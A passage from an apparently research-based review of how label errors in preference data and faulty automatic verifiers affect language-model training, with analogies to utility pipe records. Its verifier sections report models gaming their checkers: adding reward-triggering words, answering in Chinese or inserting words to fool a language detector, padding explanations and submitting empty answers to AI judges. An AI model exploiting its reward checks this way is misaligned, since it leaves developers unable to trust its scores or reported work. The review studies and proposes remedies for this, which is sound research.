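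Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their judgements contain about as much information as those of 48 independent people. The value of 0.1 is an assumption, since nobody has measured the correlation for this kind of work.

An audit could check whether annotators' preferences drift during a long session, or after they have seen many prompts about abuse or self-harm. The drift should be strongest for questions about distress and weak for neutral ones. If preferences stay stable once the audit controls for the topic, the instructions and the model that wrote the answers, the hypothesis loses support. The most direct test requires records of what each annotator saw and when, and developers rarely publish these. A chatbot's warm tone is not enough evidence, because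 its developer may have chosen that tone deliberately.

### How selection magnifies a small bias

A lead of 0.12 points is small in a single comparison, but training repeatedly favours high-scoring answers. Developers usually limit this effect with a penalty of strength λ for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal solution, an extra lead of Δ multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(Δ/λ). The table shows the result for two answers that would otherwise be equally likely.

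| Penalty strength λ | Odds multiplied by | Chance of the favoured answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

The strengths are illustrative, and real training does not reach the ideal solution exactly. The reward margin also matters under the formula. If label errors halve every lead, the chatbot learns less from the same data, exactly as if the penalty had doubled.

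Selection has a similar effect without further training when the developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that keeping the best of 16 answers raised the share containing an irrelevant keyword from 20% to 60%. The share rose because the word tended to appear in better answers, although the labeller did not favour the word itself.

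Wu's experiment with corrupted reward models shows that rising scores are not evidence that a model is picking better answers. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, had each reward model pick the best, and judged the picks with the model trained on the original labels. The improvement over a random pick shrank as corruption increased and vanished when half the labels were wrong. Yet every corrupted model, including the one trained with half its labels wrong, gave its picks higher scores when it had more answers to choose from. This is because the highest of 64 scores is almost always above the highest of four, even if the scores are unrelated to the quality of the answers.

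### A "systematic" shift that did little harm

*Beyond Binary Preferences* seems to show the opposite, since a shift in the training ratings did little harm but random errors did more. Annotators had graded each pair of answers on a seven-step scale, from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to +3 (much better). The researchers corrupted some of these grades in one of two ways and trained reward models on the result. For the "systematic shift", they moved a grade one step up or down, depending on a coin toss. For random noise, they replaced the original grade with one drawn at random from the whole scale. The table gives the average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

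| Grades corrupted | One-step shift | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

The shift results go up and down in no clear order, so differences of a few points are probably due to chance. When all the original grades were replaced with random ones, accuracy fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing.

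The size and direction of the errors explain the contrast. A one-step shift can turn "slightly better" into "equal", but never into "slightly worse", so it doesn't reverse any preference. Upward and downward shifts mostly cancel out across many pairs. Random replacement gives an answer graded "better" a negative grade three times in seven. When every pair's grade is replaced this way, the grades contain no information.

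The shift depends on the original grade and a coin toss, not on an answer's length or tone. Despite its name, it does not favour any kind of answer, so both corruptions count as random error in the sense used for pipe records. The study shows that small errors do less harm than large ones, but it did not test a patterned bias. If annotators always moved their grades one step towards the longer answer, a slight win for the shorter answer would become a tie, and a tie would become a win for the longer one. These errors would all favour longer answers, so they would not cancel out.

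### What each repair assumes

The simplest way to correct wrong labels is to ask several annotators and take the majority view. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if all three get the same pairs wrong because they favor long answers, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the biases by adding new training pairs. For jargon, for example, they took pairs in which neither answer had much of it, added jargon to the rejected answer and kept the original label. This gave the reward model many examples in which the answer with more jargon was rejected. The model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, and scores on a general benchmark hardly changed.

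But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. People had liked lists about as much as the reward models did, and flattery somewhat more, so training against these features overcorrected. The method requires the developer to know which features to discourage and how much people value them. The developer can learn this before changing the training data by having people judge a few hundred test pairs.

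Another approach is to give less weight to doubtful labels. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had an AI judge estimate the chance D that a cognitive bias had influenced each choice. They then multiplied the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))).

This factor is close to 1 for a choice that looks sound and close to 0 for one that looks biased. It equals one half at the threshold θ, and k sets how sharply it falls.

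The method was tested on questions with known answers, such as probability problems that people often get wrong. The labels were simulated, with three favouring the typical mistake for every one that favoured the right answer. Before this training, the model was right 42.4% of the time. Training on the labels in the usual way reduced that to 1.8%, because most of the labels were wrong, while training with the adjusted weights raised it to 67.6%.

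The gain depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 biases that the judge identified with over 85% accuracy, the model improved by more than 80 points. For the four where the judge's accuracy was below 55%, the improvement was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 checked examples of each bias to correct the judge, so the method still needs some verified data. They acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting an AI model decide which human choices to discount.

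A third repair leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar answers. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) represent each prompt and answer as a point, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. During training, the program matches a fixed share of the labels to the reward model's scores for similar texts and ignores the labels that fit worst. The developer has to choose that share without knowing how many labels are wrong. The method also assumes that errors are rare among similar texts. If annotators overrated every long answer on a topic, the wrong labels would agree with one another and stay in the data, as happened when a whole district recorded its cast iron as ductile iron.

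Pan and colleagues also ran a version of confident learning on five data sets. It flagged 6% of the labels in UltraFeedback, 39% in the Anthropic data that Wu used and 48% in another human data set. A flagged label may only show that people disagree, so these figures are not error rates.

### When there is no single right answer

A record of a pipe's material can be checked by digging up the pipe. Some preference labels can also be checked against facts. For example, an annotator who prefers an answer for its accuracy has made a mistake if that answer calls Lucifer a planet. But two careful people can disagree about whether a short answer is better than a thorough one, and checking the facts would not settle their disagreement.

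Some apparent errors in preference labels are choices between values. *Helpful or Safe?* describes a check of 500 random pairs from a version of UltraFeedback that reduces the four ratings to a single preferred answer. Scores from two general-purpose reward models matched the recorded preference in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. Scores from a program trained to judge safety matched it in only 45.2%, slightly below chance, so they were nearly unrelated to the labels. A developer could call these labels fairly accurate for building a helpful chatbot but could not use them to build a cautious one. The scoring programs may also be biased, so their agreement with a label does not prove it right.

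A developer can still audit such labels by first defining what they should measure, such as the majority view of a particular group of users or the judgement of experts who have time to check the facts. Judging a random sample by that standard would then serve the same purpose as field verification. If annotators chose long answers more often than the intended users would, the labels would contain a structured error by that standard, even if each individual choice was reasonable.

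Combining labels from different groups can also hide their disagreement. Suppose half of a medical chatbot's users are doctors, 90% of whom prefer the technical answer, and half are patients, 90% of whom prefer the plain one. Each answer wins half of the comparisons, so a reward model that is not told which group the user belongs to gives both the same score. Every label is correct, but the equal scores do not reflect either group's preference. Recording whether each annotator was a doctor or a patient would let the developer train the reward model to score answers separately for the two groups.

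## Wrong answers rewarded by automatic checkers

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, a program or model that marks each answer right or wrong and supplies the reward directly. Some verifiers compare the final answer with an answer key, and others run the submitted code against tests. Verifiers also make mistakes, and an AI system in training can learn to produce wrong answers that they mark right.

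### From a mark to an update

Developers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe one round of a common version:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, for example eight.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 (right) or 0 (wrong).
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
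4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

If the verifier approves two of the eight answers, each approved answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If it approves all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### Random errors and the learning signal

A verifier makes a false positive when it approves a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a right one. A right answer earns the reward with probability 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong answer earns it with probability equal to the false-positive rate. The difference between them is the learning signal:

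J = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate.

The same factor, J, shrinks the differences between pipes in the recorded-probability formula. With a false-negative rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 10%, J is 0.7. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that a model improves if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. It also predicts that random errors slow learning but don't lower the model's final accuracy.

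The researchers tested this on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that solved about 12.8% of the problems before training. A test suite marked each program, and they flipped some of the marks at random.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
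| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matched the theory. Training stopped after 1,410 updates, so the experiment can't show whether the slower runs would have caught up.

The researchers conclude from the two rows with J = 0.3 that false positives are often more damaging than false negatives. But their formula suggests that this depends on how accurate the model already is, because the size of an update depends on J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. At 12.8% accuracy, that ratio is about 2.3 times larger with the false negatives than with the false positives. Above 50% accuracy, it is larger with the false positives. This may explain why random false negatives did more harm in a school mathematics experiment cited in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026).

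### Why the error rate moves during training

A pipe's installation date is fixed, so the pipe can't move into a group with poor records, but an AI system's answers can change during training. Suppose a verifier approves every answer that contains a certain phrase, and 5% of wrong answers contain it, so the false-positive rate is 5%. Training rewards the phrase, so the model uses it more often. If every wrong answer eventually contains the phrase, the false-positive rate is 100% and J is zero, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

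A model can exploit structured false positives by learning to trigger them. It can't exploit random errors, because nothing in its answer affects whether they occur. Structured false negatives can also become less common as the model learns to avoid whatever causes the checker to reject correct answers.

### Errors injected into an arithmetic task

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared these kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can mark such sums perfectly, so the researchers could add errors to a correct verifier and still measure true accuracy throughout. They trained two main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 updates. Each update used 64 questions, with four answers to each. The table gives the models' accuracy on 500 new questions.

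| Error in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Approves half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Approves answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Approves any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
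| Approves any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning. However, OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its right answers, which seems to be more than a delay, at least within 500 updates. The false negatives tied to the formula marker did almost no lasting harm because the models stopped using the marker.

The models also found ways around a much harsher rule, which rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that caused errors in the language detector. Both models learned slowly at first, since nearly every right answer was rejected, but then improved. No workaround is possible if a verifier rejects every answer to a whole category of questions, because the model then has nothing to learn from in that category.

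The structured false positives made accuracy either stop rising too early or collapse. When the verifier approved near misses, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 updates. Nearly every answer then received the same reward, so learning stalled. Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a similar effect. The model began its answers with the word and usually still did the sum properly, but the reward did little to improve its accuracy.

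With "python" as the trigger, Qwen's accuracy fell from 20.6% before training to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the correct verifier. The model wrote something resembling a Python program and then made up its output, rather than simply adding the word to a normal answer.

The overall error rate was a poor guide to these results. In another test, the verifier approved near misses on only one side of the true value, either above or below. This meant approving fewer wrong answers than if near misses on both sides were allowed, yet the results were worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided rules pushed the models towards overestimating or underestimating.

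### What decides between a plateau and a collapse

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the trigger words with two quantities that a developer can measure before training. One is how often the trigger appears in the model's answers. The other is the trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of the answers that contain it, calculated with a correct verifier. This is positive if those answers tend to be better than the others in their group and negative if they tend to be worse.

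The researchers trained one model for each of 51 three-word phrases, using a verifier that approved every answer containing that phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
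| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct working and led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. When the phrase was "reason step by", which comes from the instructions, the model repeated the instructions and never answered. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear and did little harm.

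The last result could occur because the model learns to get sums right before it learns to earn the reward with "let me verify". If answers are independent, that phrase appears in about 22% of groups of four, compared with 42% for "reason step by". In most groups, training therefore rewards only correct sums, and once the model gets most sums right, the rare phrase no longer earns more than an honest answer.

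A verifier that severely harms one model can leave another unharmed. An instruction-trained version of Qwen never wrote "python", so it learned as well as it would have with a correct verifier. The models also did not exploit the trigger when "python" earned a wrong approval only half the time. The main pattern held for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and across three repeated runs of the smaller models. But the researchers chose the errors themselves and used only one kind of arithmetic, so the results do not show how often real verifiers have such triggers.

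### Testing a verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues studied a task closer to an office procedure, in which a model had to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The researchers could calculate exactly which facts had determined each decision. A generous verifier rewarded any explanation whose facts were enough to settle the decision, however many irrelevant ones it added. The model learned to list about eight facts when three mattered. Its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while the generous verifier gave it 0.940. Training with an exact verifier raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

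An outdated verifier did little harm. The researchers deleted one rule from the verifier's copy of the access policy, so it misjudged some decisions. The models still reached 0.875 and 0.840 in two runs, within the range of the runs with the exact verifier. The outdated verifier scored explanations too low, but it usually ranked better ones above worse ones. Similarly, if every sewer pipe's grade is off by the same amount, the worst pipes still rank first.

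The researchers measured this before training as selection error, the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. It was 21% for the generous verifier but at most about 4% for two outdated ones. A verifier that checked only whether the model had named the right decision had a selection error of 50%, equal to chance. At the same selection error, verifiers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low, though that ratio comes from one set of runs with a small model. In ten further runs with other settings, the generous verifier always did some harm, but much less than in the original runs, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

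### Errors in real verifiers

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors, including many errors that were not deliberately introduced. Programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of a set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. In one experiment, such false rejections slowed early learning and lowered final accuracy by almost three points.

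Tests for computer programs tend to miss faults. For 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, an automated attacker found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be faulty. A model does not necessarily exploit such gaps. In one experiment with incomplete tests, false approvals raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed and the share of answers wrongly rewarded did not grow over 800 updates.

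When AI judges make mistakes, they often approve wrong answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a judge approved 34% of wrong answers and rejected 16% of right ones. Some judges approve responses that contain no real answer, and larger judges are not reliably safer. Training can collapse when a model finds such a weakness. In one experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers. Exceptions include a reward model that approved only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends on what the verifier checks and who built it.

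In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a coding model with two AI judges of different sizes. The best true score was 0.871 with the larger judge and 0.704 with the smaller, compared with 0.900 when the researchers ran the actual tests. With the smaller judge, the reward kept rising after the true score had begun to fall. The researchers ran each judge only once, so they could not identify which of its errors were responsible.

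### How much random error training can tolerate

Plesner and colleagues got more encouraging results when they injected random errors into the same coding task. In one version, they flipped every test result for every answer in a group. With 20% of groups flipped, the average score stayed within one point of clean training, and with 30% it stayed within about two. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than one point.

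Flipping a whole group reverses all its advantages. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, so it keeps the correct sign when p is below 50%. Flipping single answers can also change their order within a group. At an error rate of 10%, flipping single answers lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while flipping whole groups lowered it only to 0.891. The researchers drew new errors each time a question came up, so these results do not apply to a verifier that gets the same question wrong every time.

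Earlier research reported that models learned almost as well from entirely incorrect answer keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the supposedly incorrect keys and found that at least 16% were right. After they removed these, training on the remaining wrong keys lowered accuracy by 9 points on a standard mathematics test, about the same result as rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required format.

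The wrong keys were mistakes made by a model, so the model in training could easily reproduce them. When a question's key is wrong, the verifier rejects every right answer and approves one wrong answer, so J is negative for that question even if most other keys are correct. Zhu and Kang found that real errors also did harm. In a database-query collection, 372 of 600 sampled examples were faulty, and training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on corrected ones.

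Plesner and colleagues' title therefore conflicts less with Zhu and Kang's than it seems, because one experiment used random errors that kept changing and the other used fixed wrong keys. Other disagreements remain. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which one Qwen model still reached 72% accuracy when 40% of questions had flipped rewards, compared with 76% without errors. A Llama model in the same study collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

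Another experiment gave a Qwen mathematics model random rewards. Its accuracy rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards, whereas J = 0 predicts no improvement. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. The test problems may have been in the Qwen model's training data, since it could reconstruct more than half of them from the first 60% of their text. Other researchers attribute the gain to a detail of the update rule or to the strength of the original model. The cause matters for the whole field because 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used a Qwen model.

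### Remedies and the errors they address

Most remedies have faced only one kind of error in testing. The table gives examples from Gupta and Joshi's review.

| Remedy | Error in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the reward for an estimated false-negative rate | Rejections that depend on format | Score of 31.2 instead of 20.4 |
| Send rejected answers to a second, small AI verifier | Right answers that rules reject | Gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per update |
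| Retrain an AI judge on its known weaknesses | Exploitable false positives | Prevented all eight collapses |
| Repair the 18 worst sets of tests | Faulty code that passes | Removed about half of the wrongly rewarded answers |

Reward correction works like the corrected loss for pipe records and also assumes constant error rates. It failed on wrong answer keys even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true rates, and nobody has tested it against exploitable false positives. A second verifier that checks only rejections cannot catch wrong approvals, and it may wrongly approve some answers itself. After the judge was retrained, a new search still found weaknesses that could be exploited 9% to 31% of the time.

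Egashira and colleagues tried using the correct verifier for some of the updates. When they used it once every ten updates, performance mostly improved late instead of plateauing. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second update. The models usually kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working.

A developer who sees only the verifier's marks can't tell whether such help is necessary. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the complete training record would look the same whether all the approved answers were right or some were wrong. A utility likewise can't tell from its failure log alone whether all the entries are correct.

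Their remedy is to audit some approved answers and adjust the updates so that the wrong ones become less likely, without slowing the overall rise in approvals. They tested it on a task in which a small model had to replace a sequence of digits, while the verifier checked only the last two. Each question included a hint in which only the last two digits were right. Without audits, the verifier approved 99.4% of the trained model's answers, but only 2.2% were right. Auditing a quarter of the approved answers raised the share of right answers to 95.2%, and auditing all of them raised it to 97.2%.

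The task was easier to audit than most real work. The auditors made no mistakes, and the verifier never rejected a right answer. However, the audits covered the model's answers as it trained, which a check before training cannot do. In another study in the review, a verifier caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring how often the verifier accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, using the model's own answers at the start and end of training.

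### Contractors who learn what a score rewards

The people who write the records may respond to a risk score, even though the pipes do not. These experiments trained language models and did not test repair crews, so applying the results to crews is an inference. Suppose a water company pays contractors a bonus when a repaired main has no second leak within a year, and its software finds second leaks by matching asset numbers. Before the bonus, crews entered the wrong number on one job in twenty, whichever pipe they were repairing. With the bonus in place, a crew that returns to fix a second leak on the same main can keep its bonus by entering the number of a neighboring main.

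The new errors would be concentrated on the least reliable mains, the ones a risk model most needs to identify. A person can make a clerical slip on purpose, whereas a language model can't learn to trigger a random flip of its mark. A low error rate in an audit from before the bonus is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of records that now affect someone's pay.

How often a trigger appears at first probably predicts less well whether people will learn to exploit it than whether language models will. A model has to produce the trigger by chance before training can reinforce it, while a contractor can work out a trick or hear about it from a colleague. But the models in the arithmetic experiment wrote 128,000 answers in 500 updates, and a crew may file only a few reports a day. Crews also know that a false report can get someone killed, and most may never falsify one.

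Conditional advantage may transfer better. If inspectors earn points for attaching photographs, which careful inspectors already do more often, the habit may spread without making inspections worse, although the points will no longer identify the careful inspectors. If they earn points for the number of sewers they grade in a day, hurrying will spread instead.

A utility can look for such changes by checking a random sample of records before and after a score starts to affect pay or workload. The sample should include records that look satisfactory, because those earn the reward. In the bonus example, someone would have to visit a few repaired mains with no second leak on file and look for a newer repair.
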